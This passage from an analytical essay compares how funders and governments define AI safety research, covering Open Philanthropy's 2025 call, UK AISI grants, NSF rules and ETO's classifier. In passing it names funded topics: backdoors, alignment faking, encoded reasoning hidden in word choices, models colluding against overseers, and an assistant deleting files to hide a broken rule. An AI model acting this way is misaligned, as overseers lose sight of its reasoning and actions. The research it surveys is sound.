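A foundation that funds AI safety research has to use its general idea of the field to accept or reject particular applicants. Its requests for proposals can therefore be much more exact than the Singapore Consensus, which nobody has to apply to a real project. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research, is unusually detailed. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets its money mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's funders, describes it as by far the biggest.

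### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Researchers could ask for anything from credits for using commercial models to money to start a new institute. They first sent a 300-word summary, and staff invited promising applicants to submit a full plan. Applications closed in April 2025, though staff considered some late ones.

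The call lists 21 research areas in five clusters. A star marks the eight areas that staff were especially keen to fund, and a dagger marks three where they set a higher bar.

| Cluster | Areas | Starred | Daggered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Planting a hidden behaviour in a model, then testing whether safety training removes it |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out when a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training |
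| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Reading a model's internal signals to catch it producing false statements |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of an output too rare to turn up in ordinary testing |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New plans for aligning systems far more capable than people |

Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside the 21 listed areas, but every project "should either study LLMs or have insights that are plausibly transferable to LLMs" (large language models). A study of how a driverless car's vision system performs in fog would probably fail that condition, although ETO's definition includes it.

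### The two scenarios behind the list

Open Philanthropy chose the areas with two possible futures in mind. In one, AI agents learn within a few years to do most of today's office and professional work, and people give them influence over the economy, governments or armed forces. The main worry in this future is misalignment. An agent might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users, and it would be well placed to pursue them.

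In the other scenario, AI systems that can do AI research speed up progress until some systems far exceed human abilities. Many safety techniques could then stop working, because they rely on the AI being unable to outsmart the people in charge of it. For example, companies often train models on human ratings, and a system that could fool the raters could earn high marks for bad behaviour. Oversight could also fail if a system learned to tell a test from a real chance to do damage. Open Philanthropy calls this kind of misalignment speculative, but argues that experiments on today's models can show how likely it is and how to prevent it.

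These scenarios focus the call on catastrophic risk, even though it sets no minimum level of harm. Staff warned that they might ask applicants to connect their proposals to the scenarios, which would be hard for someone who studies racial bias in a hiring program.

The focus is also narrower than catastrophe in general. A terrorist could use an obedient chatbot with no goals of its own to help make a pathogen. Open Philanthropy allows for that danger in one area, on removing dangerous knowledge from models, but neither scenario is about it. The starred areas mostly concern models that misbehave without anyone telling them to.

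### What the area rules leave out

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), short for "technical AI safety request for proposals", is a separate guide to the 21 areas that defines the boundary much more precisely. For the starred area on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, it says "Proposals should focus on inputs that make AIs competently pursue undesirable goals". Work on inputs that make a model hallucinate, misunderstand or make a mistake doesn't qualify.

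For this area, Open Philanthropy wants research on flexible behaviour directed at a goal. Suppose an office assistant built on a language model deletes a client's files. A study of the failure would qualify if the assistant deleted the files to hide that it had broken a rule, and did something similar when researchers changed the circumstances. It would not qualify if the assistant had misread an instruction. Most jailbreak research would not qualify either, because it only tries to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that there is no clear line between competent and incompetent failures.

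Open Philanthropy's reason for this rule is that it expects "incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers make their models more capable. The rule resembles a differential-impact criterion because it excludes problems that ordinary progress should fix, but it relies on a prediction, not a measurement. The Singapore Consensus includes research on stopping models from making false statements, so a project on hallucination could count as safety research under that framework but be ineligible for this funding. The prediction may be too optimistic, as the 2026 International AI Safety Report still lists unreliable systems among the risks. Even so, companies have their own reasons to fix such faults, which weakens the case for philanthropic funding.

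In the area called "externalizing reasoning", researchers try to build models that do more of their thinking in written steps that people can read. Companies already develop such models because they perform well, so proposals have to "push further toward externalized reasoning than commercial researchers are already incentivized to do". Applicants should aim to widen the gap between a model's performance with written reasoning and its performance without it.

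Suppose a model scores 70 on a test when it reasons in writing and 40 when it answers immediately. A method that raised the scores to 80 and 50 would improve the model but leave the gap at 30. A method that kept the first score at 70 and cut the second to 30 would widen the gap to 40. This second method would suit the call better because more of the model's thinking would be open to inspection, although the model would do no better on the test.

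Open Philanthropy also requires researchers who design more transparent kinds of model to eventually build one "at least as capable as the small Pythia-70m model", since a design that works only in very small models may not help with real language models. In another research area, though, applicants can study tiny artificial networks as long as the results could explain something about larger ones.

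Some eligible work would make models more capable. One starred area includes research on drawing out everything a model can do, so that evaluators don't underestimate it before release. Open Philanthropy suggests that researchers might find and remove the parts of a model that are only "noise", which could improve its performance. None of the area rules requires applicants to show that their methods help safety more than capability.

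Other rules only determine which area a project belongs in. In the area on alternatives to adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave), a project must improve the behaviour of a single model. A system in which one model watches another doesn't qualify there, but it could qualify under control evaluations, which test whether such systems would stop an AI trying to sabotage its developers. Applying one area's rules to a company's whole research programme would exclude work that the same funder is eager to support.

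### The same funder's other calls

Open Philanthropy directs people whose proposals don't fit its technical call to two of its other calls, one on AI governance and one on better evaluations of what models can do. It lists them under a heading about "other funding for AI safety research", so it evidently regards both as safety research.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance covers six subjects:

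- technical tools for governance, such as ways to protect a model's trained parameters from theft;
- government policy;
- the policies of leading AI companies;
- international agreements;
- law;
- strategic analysis of how AI might develop and what could go wrong.

The call excludes work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". It also excludes proposals that fit another of the funder's AI calls better, even if they are safety research. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for a later round had a deadline of 25 January 2026.

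A lawyer who drafts liability rules for the makers of dangerous models could therefore get money from the governance call, although her work isn't technical. The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research, so it wouldn't cover her work. If she worked on copyright in training data, she probably wouldn't qualify for the governance call either.

Coefficient Giving has a separate call for work on biological threats, with a deadline of 11 May 2026. In it, the funder warns that AI could make it easier for people with bad intentions to develop new biological weapons. Eligible topics include clean air, protective equipment, and safeguards for AI and biotechnology, according to *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, a listing of the same call. The Singapore Consensus includes some similar work, such as screening DNA orders, in AI safety. Coefficient Giving could fund such a project from its biosecurity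 budget, so a count of its AI safety grants might miss it.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving also opened a call on global health and wellbeing as AI transforms society. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) reports that the funder expected to allocate $10 million to $30 million, with applications open until 21 August. The money is for research, policy and other work on the risks and benefits of AI for people in poorer countries. It explicitly excludes building new AI tools to treat particular diseases. The call could cover harms that the technical call leaves out, but it is less clear that Coefficient Giving would class the work as AI safety, since the call belongs to its health programme, which has other aims. Coefficient Giving has also helped pay for a US National Science Foundation programme on AI safety.

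The 2025 technical call doesn't seem to have a direct successor yet. Manifund's list of Coefficient Giving's open calls on 1 November 2026 includes requests for training programmes and events, but no general technical call. One may follow. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes placements with the funder for trainee researchers and mentions writing part of a "future RFP".

Coefficient Giving launched its newest AI safety call, Project Tailwind, in September 2026 for people who want to found organisations. Its *About Project Tailwind* describes critical problems "that no one owns" and compares the institutions it wants with aviation's accident investigators and medicine's trial regulators. Manifund reports that funding ranges from $200,000 for a new venture to more than $200 million for a large one, and that staff automatically filter out proposals unrelated to catastrophic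 risks from AI. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* suggests projects but says its list "isn't close to comprehensive".

Coefficient Giving's published eligibility rules are a poor guide to all the safety research it funds, because open calls are only part of its grantmaking. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The technical call's expected budget was about 11% of that. In 2026 the funder made a single grant of $160 million, four times the call's planned spending, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research rather than through applications.

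### Where other funders draw the line

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly supports academic researchers. According to a listing of its call, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, it sought technical research on how to understand, predict and control risks from frontier AI, so that people can deploy these systems with confidence. It offered two tiers of grants, one of up to $1 million and one from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years.

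Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences ran two more AI safety calls in 2026, one on interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and one on multi-agent safety with Google DeepMind and other partners. In its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy treated interpretability as one of five clusters and was interested in interactions between models mainly where they might send hidden messages or work together against their overseers. A call devoted to multi-agent safety leaves more room for other problems, such as agents with different owners failing to cooperate.

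Schmidt Sciences also funds research that makes AI more capable, so it has to distinguish safety research from capabilities research within its own portfolio. It now calls its safety work "Science of Trustworthy AI", so searching its programmes only for the word "safety" could miss the main one. As of 1 November 2026 it had announced no winners from any of the three calls, which makes it hard to judge how it applied their scope.

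The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million and had distributed most of it by the end of 2025. Manifund thinks the fund is winding down, and quotes a statement that the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". This restriction, which is probably partly due to the amount left, might exclude a sound long-term study of how models develop goals.

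The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, is concerned about a different danger. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* warns that computing power, talent and decisions are becoming too concentrated, which could harm both innovation and safety. The institute offers grants, offices and computing power for AI-driven science as well as safety, and prefers people who will work in person at its hubs. A biologist who runs AI models on local machines to speed up her experiments might get a grant from Foresight. Coefficient Giving would have no reason to fund her under its technical call, because her work doesn't make any AI system safer.

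Some conditions concern the applicant rather than the research. Manifund describes a $5 million safety fund from Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. The fund covers subjects such as interpretability and the oversight of AI systems, but applicants must be based in the United States or Britain, and start-ups that sell AI training data can't apply.

### Eligibility rules as accounting rules

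The rules in the 2025 guide are specific enough that two people could often agree on how to apply them. For research on removing dangerous knowledge, for instance, Open Philanthropy requires applicants to test their methods against a team playing the attacker. The team gets full access to the model, along with some of the facts the method was supposed to remove, and tries to recover the rest.

If a developer had tried to remove 1,000 facts about a virus from a model, attackers might retrain the model on 500 of them and ask it about the other 500. Correct answers would show that the model had kept the knowledge. Checking whether a project uses this test is much easier than deciding whether the project makes AI more trustworthy.

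Staff apply a call's rules and can reject proposals that use the right terms to describe something else. But outsiders learn little from these decisions. Open Philanthropy, for example, said it would give no feedback on most initial applications to its governance call, so others cannot check whether it treated similar proposals alike.

The rules also combine two judgements that an accountant would have to separate, whether a project is safety research and whether this particular funder should pay for it. Open Philanthropy describes its 21 areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and not as a list of the objectively most important ones. In the guide, it explains the daggers partly by saying that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". That is a good reason for a foundation to be cautious with its money, but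 it would be an absurd test for a company's accounts, because work on a new theory of alignment would stop counting as safety research if the assessor didn't understand it.

The guide also gives some research low priority because it is difficult. This includes some work on backdoors, which are behaviours hidden in a model until a particular input triggers them, such as telling a tampered model from a clean one or removing the backdoor. Open Philanthropy calls these valuable research areas, but prefers work on catching the triggering input while the model is running, because the other problems are harder. A company that worked on those harder problems would still be doing safety research by any reasonable definition.

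Funders may also turn down good work because of limited budgets or staff time. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed on 7 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the submitted projects than planned. More generally, it expects to keep turning down many good proposals, and says that staff time is the main limit on its work.

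A subject can also be missing from a funder's grants because nobody has submitted a promising application to work on it. In Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, staff say that they and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see.

Neglectedness, or how little attention a problem gets relative to its importance, causes the most trouble for accounting. One starred area covers encoded reasoning, in which a model hides part of its thinking in the wording of its written steps. It might store the result of a calculation by choosing between "Sure" and "Alright". Open Philanthropy would fund proposals in this area only if they studied encoded reasoning, partly because researchers had neglected it. Proposals could also study other forms of misleading reasoning.

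That makes sense for a charity, whose next dollar does more good where few others are spending. But if the call succeeds and a hundred laboratories start working on encoded reasoning, the funder might sensibly remove it from the list. If a developer used the list to calculate its safety share, and 20 of its 1,000 researchers worked on encoded reasoning, its reported share would then fall by 2 percentage points even though those researchers were still running the same experiments.

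The rule about going further than commercial research would be even stranger in a company's accounts. A developer could count a project only if it had no business reason to do it, so a safeguard would stop counting as soon as customers began to ask for it. The resulting figure would be useful for showing what a company does for safety beyond its own interest. But it would not measure the total amount of safety research, and the company would have to report its own motives to calculate it.

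## Government research programmes in the United Kingdom and the United States

Governments also fund AI safety research through open calls. A company looking for a neutral definition might trust a government's list of subjects more than a charity's, although governments can change their funders' mandates. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and by the middle of 2025 both had removed the word "safety" from their institute's name.

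### The British institute's first plan

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a smaller government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) tasked it with testing advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and sharing information with other governments, companies and the public. AISI doesn't regulate companies or certify systems as safe.

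Officials expected its early tests to cover four subjects:

- abilities that could help criminals, hackers or people trying to make weapons;
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms and damage to trust in democracy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and its protection against theft;
- signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

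The research plans also mentioned tools to check training data for bias. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. AISI later appointed Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, to lead its work on societal impacts.

This definition included harms such as bias, but only in the most advanced systems. The plan would have covered a study of racial bias in a leading chatbot, but probably not the same study of a simple credit-scoring program.

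### The change of name in Britain

A Conservative government wrote that plan. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

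Kyle gave Parliament his reasons ten days later, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He argued that Britain could not benefit from AI without reducing its risks, and that the new name better described what the team had always done. He added that the institute's work did not focus on deciding what counts as bias, which his department handled elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) also pointed to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He thought the name change matched what the public expected of such an institute.

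The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports fears that the government was moving from safety to national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was among the worried experts. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reports that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the new name disappointing because of the shift away from bias and transparency.

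Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is hard to accept as a description of the institute's official scope, because the 2023 plan included bias and discrimination. It may still be a fair description of how staff spent their time, since the plan lists tests that the institute would "likely" run and doesn't show how many it ran.

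Sending bias research to another programme is a reasonable way to divide the work, and a government body that judges which chatbot answers are biased could easily look like a censor. However, AISI tests some leading models before their release, which most outside researchers can't do. Kyle named other programmes on fairness but didn't explain who would check unreleased models for bias.

"Security" in AISI's remit also covers more than crime and war. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them, and said the institute would be critical to dealing with that danger. AISI's remit therefore still includes models that deceive their operators with no criminal involved, and the institute soon put more grant money into that problem than into any other.

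### Three British calls with different boundaries

AISI opened three main calls for outside research between October 2024 and July 2025. The budgets for the first two come from Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The other terms come from official pages.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
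|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Budget | £4 million at first, with £8.5 million planned overall | £5 million | £15 million at launch; over £27 million awarded |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
| Eligible work | Protecting society and infrastructure from the effects of AI | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, with other topics welcome | Alignment and control |
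| Left out | Work on making the models themselves safer | No topic by name in the official listing | Work on harms that don't come from misaligned systems |

The first call focused on systemic safety rather than model safety, the usual subject of technical safety research. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) describes systemic safety as safeguarding societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of AI, and model safety as making the models less dangerous. A companion guide, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), uses misinformation as an example. Helping people to trust legitimate news, even when AI systems are often unreliable, was in scope, but training a model to make fewer false statements was not.

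The Singapore Consensus would probably cover both projects, but AISI left out work on the models because it was already testing models and wanted outside research to complement its own tests.

The guide's examples extend well beyond AI laboratories to insurance against AI failures, new teaching methods, retraining for workers, and the risks of relying on AI to manage farms and water supplies. AISI asked for work on problems likely to arise within two to five years and was less interested in highly advanced systems that might take much longer to build. Two examples involve bias, one in transport systems and the other in emergency services. Four months after the call opened, the government announced that bias was outside the institute's focus.

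More than 300 groups applied, and AISI chose 20. It had said beforehand that it might use partial randomisation to help decide which proposals reached the expert panel. Because so few applicants succeeded, and chance may have played a part, the list of winners is a poor guide to what AISI regards as safety research.

The Challenge Fund opened less than three weeks after the change of name. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four areas, which cover both models and society. AISI (2025) describes the fund as "broadly constructed" to support projects that contribute to safe AI development, so the grant rules still used the word "safe". The main restriction, set out in AISI's *Grants*, is that projects must be research that would not happen without the institute's funding. A laboratory with a wealthy donor could fail that condition even if its subject was suitable.

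The Alignment Project had the narrowest scope and the most money. In AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the institute sets two challenges, and every project must address at least one:

- how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them;
- how to design systems that don't attempt such actions in the first place.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced problems of the time, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The institute wanted ideas from many fields, including cognitive science, as long as they were relevant to misaligned AI. An economist studying job losses could apply to the systemic programme but would have had little chance in the alignment programme.

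This rule still left applicants unsure. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) records that they asked about policy studies, hardware security, data privacy and computer vision. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* advised people to apply if in doubt and let the institute decide. Other governments, charities and companies contributed money, and each could score applications by its own criteria, so similar proposals might get different answers depending on which funder was interested.

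Suppose one team trains a model to admit when it has hidden a mistake from its supervisors, and another studies how hospitals cope when an AI service fails. The hospital study would have suited the systemic grants but not the Alignment Project, and the reverse was true of the training project. Both teams could have applied to the Challenge Fund. AISI evidently considered both kinds of work worth funding, and it used separate calls to fill different gaps.

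In March 2026, AISI expected to reopen the Alignment Project that summer. By August, its *The Alignment Project* reported that the first round had funded more than 60 projects, that applications were closed, and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. AISI still expected to run other academic grants. By then, the project's supporters included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so adding government and company spending together could count the same grants twice.

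### The National Science Foundation's rules

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, wrote a stricter definition before either institute existed. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for a programme run with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, with up to $800,000 for each smaller project and up to $1.5 million for each larger one. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme, but NSF ran the reviews and chose the winners.

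A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component. The term covers large language models, but also driverless cars and programs that help doctors, courts or banks. NSF asks developers to make sure that undesirable behaviour does not arise once people are using the system. Its examples are:

- obvious mistakes, such as wrong predictions and crashes;
- silent failures, such as a system that is confident about data unlike anything it has seen before;
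- systems that competently pursue an objective nobody intended.

In its own 2025 call, Open Philanthropy sought work on unintended objectives but not on ordinary mistakes. NSF also set no minimum level of harm. Applicants had to explain why the safety properties they proposed to study were critical to the system, but the potential harm could be limited to one misdiagnosed patient.

The demands for evidence were unusually specific. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, either as a mathematical claim or as one they could test by experiment. They then had to list the conditions under which the claim would hold, and provide and rigorously validate a method for measuring how far it held. The largest projects had to include experiments on a real system.

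Suppose engineers use machine learning to help a delivery drone find a place to land. They might claim that the drone will come within two metres of a person no more than once in 100,000 landings, in daylight and in winds below 40 kilometres an hour. They would need a way to estimate the true rate, and simulations and flights to check the estimate. A promise to make drones "more trustworthy" would not be enough. NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked the required safety plan or validation section.

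This approach suits systems with a clear task but is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because nobody can list all the situations in which people will use it. NSF partly allowed for this by accepting experimental evidence as well as proofs, and by inviting work on monitoring systems for unexpected behaviour. But an early, exploratory study of whether models might deceive people would have had trouble meeting these conditions.

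NSF excluded four kinds of work. Three of the four were applying existing machine-learning methods without considering safety characteristics such as robustness, studying learning-enabled systems without also studying their safety, and proposals that "increase safety primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on standard tasks.

For example, suppose a project raises the accuracy of software that looks for tumours in medical scans from 95% to 97% by training a larger model. It would be out of scope, because it would prevent some missed tumours only as a by-product of better general performance. A project that teaches the software to recognise unusual scans and refer them to a doctor could qualify, even if average accuracy stayed at 95%.

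The clause is a version of the differential-impact criterion. It is easier to apply than the Singapore Consensus's phrase "merely more powerful" because a reviewer can ask how the proposed method is supposed to improve safety. But the clause doesn't limit how much a project may improve capability. If the method for handling unusual scans also raised ordinary accuracy by ten points, the project could still qualify, because the safety gain would not depend on the gain in accuracy.

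Performance and safety are also hard to separate in some systems. For software that detects pedestrians, accuracy on the standard test is arguably a measure of safety. NSF excluded gains in metrics "unrelated to safety", so reviewers had to decide whether a given metric was related. NSF sent applicants the reviews of their own proposals but otherwise keeps reviews confidential, so other people can't see how it settled such cases.

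The fourth exclusion, research on securing systems against adversaries, would rule out most work on jailbreaks. NSF gave no reason in the solicitation, but it probably wanted to avoid overlap with the cybersecurity research it funds through other programmes.

NSF announced the first $10.9 million of awards in 2023. ExecutiveGov reports that the money went to 11 projects, including work on safety-aware learning algorithms. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the solicitation.

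### From safety to standards in the United States

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency best known for measurement and technical standards. Its early strategy was to develop the science of AI safety, publish good practice and help other organisations adopt it. In June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

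In its statement on the change, the Department of Commerce replaced CAISI's focus on safety with a mission combining security, technical standards and commercial competition. The centre would agree voluntary tests with AI companies and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would compare American systems with those of rival countries and look for backdoors in foreign models. It would also help protect American companies from what the department considered unnecessary regulation abroad.

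Lutnick's reason was that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and he wanted to stop both from holding companies back. There is also a practical reason to concentrate on demonstrable risks, since testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws more easily than they can agree on whether its answers are fair.

Some researchers objected to the direction of policy before the change of name. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its instructions to the institute's outside partners and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". One researcher who worked with the institute told the magazine that ordinary people would end up with unfair and unsafe AI systems. Bias remained on the American agenda, but the administration mainly wanted to remove what it saw as political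 slant, while the earlier work on fairness dealt with discrimination. Funding for research on "bias" could therefore go to quite different projects.

Both governments shifted their focus towards the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, but they treated loss of control differently. Kyle mentioned it and AISI then ran a large funding call for alignment research, whereas the American statement omitted it. Someone could argue that experiments in which models deceive their overseers make loss of control a demonstrable risk, but a cautious official could just as easily exclude such work.

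### Other public programmes

Other public bodies draw further boundaries. In its *Defence and security grand challenge AI security call for proposals 2024* (2024), the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, sought work on the kind of security problem that NSF had excluded. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British body that backs high-risk research, issued the call in *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 proposal guidelines* (2025) under its Safeguarded AI programme. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is a partner in the Alignment Project and also has its own research programme, run by CIFAR, a Canadian research charity.

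| Programme | Scope | Money | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Institute defence call | Security of models, data and the learning process; AI in cybersecurity; tests of safeguards | Projects of three to six months | Work should relate to defence or national security |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Mathematical models and proofs that give measurable guarantees about an AI system's behaviour | £59 million; ARIA pays all project costs | Leaves out safety methods that can't lead to such guarantees |
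| Canadian institute's research programme | Technical and social risks, including fake content and alignment | Part of a C$50 million budget for the institute over five years | Includes bias; one team it funds studies bias against dialects |

ARIA and NSF both want strong evidence that a system will behave safely, but ARIA sets a higher standard by emphasising mathematical guarantees. Much of the experimental work that the Alignment Project funds could not meet that standard, even though ARIA is one of the project's supporters.

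### One project under several mandates

A study testing whether a leading chatbot gives worse medical advice to patients who write in a regional dialect would have fitted AISI's November 2023 plan to study biased outputs. By February 2025 it was outside the institute's focus, although the researchers could have turned to the government's fairness programme. NSF might have accepted it as a study of reliability in unfamiliar conditions if the researchers had defined an acceptable error rate and a way to test it. Canada's safety programme already funds research on dialect bias.

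The team could have run the same experiment throughout, while the funder's mandate changed or another office became responsible for fairness. Governments have good reasons to organise work this way. Voters can replace ministers whose priorities they dislike, and a small institute may achieve more by concentrating on weapons tests that only a state can safely run. But these reasons have little to do with whether the dialect study prevents harm from AI.

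It also makes public spending hard to track. If Britain moved £5 million of bias research from AISI to another programme, a count based on the institute's budget would show safety research falling by £5 million, even though the amount of work stayed the same. Researchers also have a reason to change their wording. A group that applied for "AI safety" money in 2023 might call the same work "AI security" in a British application two years later.

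## A broad classifier from the Emerging Technology Observatory

Funders describe research they would like to see, but counting papers requires sorting research that already exists, regardless of who funded it or what they called it. ETO began doing this in 2023 for its Research Almanac, an online dashboard of trends in AI research. ETO's *Introducing Research Almanac* uses the share of English-language AI research that concerns safety as an example of what users could look up.

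ETO belongs to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reports that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy. ETO's researchers nevertheless chose a broad definition instead of one limited to threats to humanity's survival. ETO explains that they had no accepted standard to use because the field had no authoritative journal and the leading research repositories had no single category for it.

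### An earlier count of three topics

CSET had already tried a narrower count. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for technical research on three subjects:

- robustness, or keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions and under attack;
- interpretability, or understanding how models work internally;
- reward learning, in which a system works out what people want instead of following a goal that its designers wrote down.

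They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters based on citations. A keyword search found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of their terms and at least half were about AI. They read some titles from each and kept 13 clusters, then sampled papers from those and dropped any cluster where less than 40% seemed relevant. The remaining eight clusters held 15,197 papers, compared with over 1.9 million in all mostly-AI clusters, so they concluded that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research.

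Toner and Acharya acknowledge that counting whole clusters brings in irrelevant papers and misses relevant ones elsewhere. They set aside a 1,268-paper cluster on the risks and future of AI because too few of its papers were about AI by their measure, although it included some of the best-known writing on AI safety. They were also unsure about reward learning, since much of that work aimed to make robots respond better to individual users. Their estimate of the share of relevant papers in one reward-learning cluster is 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix.

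### The definition and its rules

ETO later labeled each paper separately. It defines AI safety research as work that tries to make sure AI systems do their intended job in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects". The definition specifies real-world use because a system that does well in the laboratory can still fail when real conditions differ from its training data or when somebody feeds it malicious inputs.

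The definition sets no minimum level of harm and covers narrow systems as well as chatbots. It usually includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and monitoring and controlling AI systems. It also usually includes work on training users and developers, or on helping AI systems cooperate with people.

Safety has to be an article's main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated paper isn't enough. The article must also relate directly to how systems behave in use. The table pairs included subjects with similar ones that are excluded.

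| Ordinarily counts | Ordinarily doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values | An argument that utilitarian ethics is better than rival theories |
| Making a system's performance hold up when its input data change | Improving accuracy or training efficiency in general |
| Defending an AI system against malicious inputs | Using AI to detect intruders on a computer network |
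| Finding bias in the data used to develop a system | Responsible ways of producing training data that don't affect how the system behaves |
| Ways a deployed system could directly harm people | How widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government |

The classifier also excludes research agendas, surveys of researchers and most privacy-preserving machine learning. Privacy methods are mostly excluded under the rule on training data, because they often protect the people whose records go into a model. But research to stop a medical chatbot from revealing one patient's records to another could arguably still qualify, because that harm would happen when the system is used.

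ETO's rule on network intruders conflicts with the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, which lists AI tools for cyber defence under societal resilience. ETO's definition requires AI to be the source of the danger, so using AI to solve a security problem it didn't cause doesn't qualify.

The rules on policy are harder to apply. Interventions "related to AI governance" are included, but public policy research is less likely to qualify. A study of how hospital managers should supervise diagnostic software would probably count, while a proposal to make hospitals legally liable for its mistakes probably wouldn't. When an article's subject or its relevance to AI is unclear, staff assume it doesn't count.

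### Inferring what a system is for

ETO's definition depends on a system's intended functions, which developers don't always state. Without evidence to the contrary, ETO assumes that developers don't intend anything "a reasonable third party would condemn", such as something illegal. Staff can therefore assume that the makers of driverless cars don't want their cars to kill people, and that the designers of credit-scoring programs don't want illegal racial discrimination. Both kinds of harm then count as side effects, and research on preventing them counts as safety research.

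The rule works well when nearly everyone condemns the harm. It helps less with a social media feed that keeps teenagers online until three in the morning, because its designers may intend that and reasonable people disagree about whether it is unacceptable.

Read literally, the definition would count research as safety research if it made a government's facial recognition system more reliable, even if the government openly built the system to track its critics. Tracking critics would be the system's intended function. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test avoids this problem because it depends on whether research aims to prevent harm.

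ETO also refers to the intent of an AI system's "creator or deployer" without specifying whose intent matters if they disagree. If a company releases an open-weight model for office work and a criminal runs it to write scam messages, the criminal intends the scams but the company doesn't. A sensible reader would count research on preventing such misuse as AI safety research, and ETO's staff probably would too, but only by going by the company's intent rather than the criminal's.

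### How the classifier works

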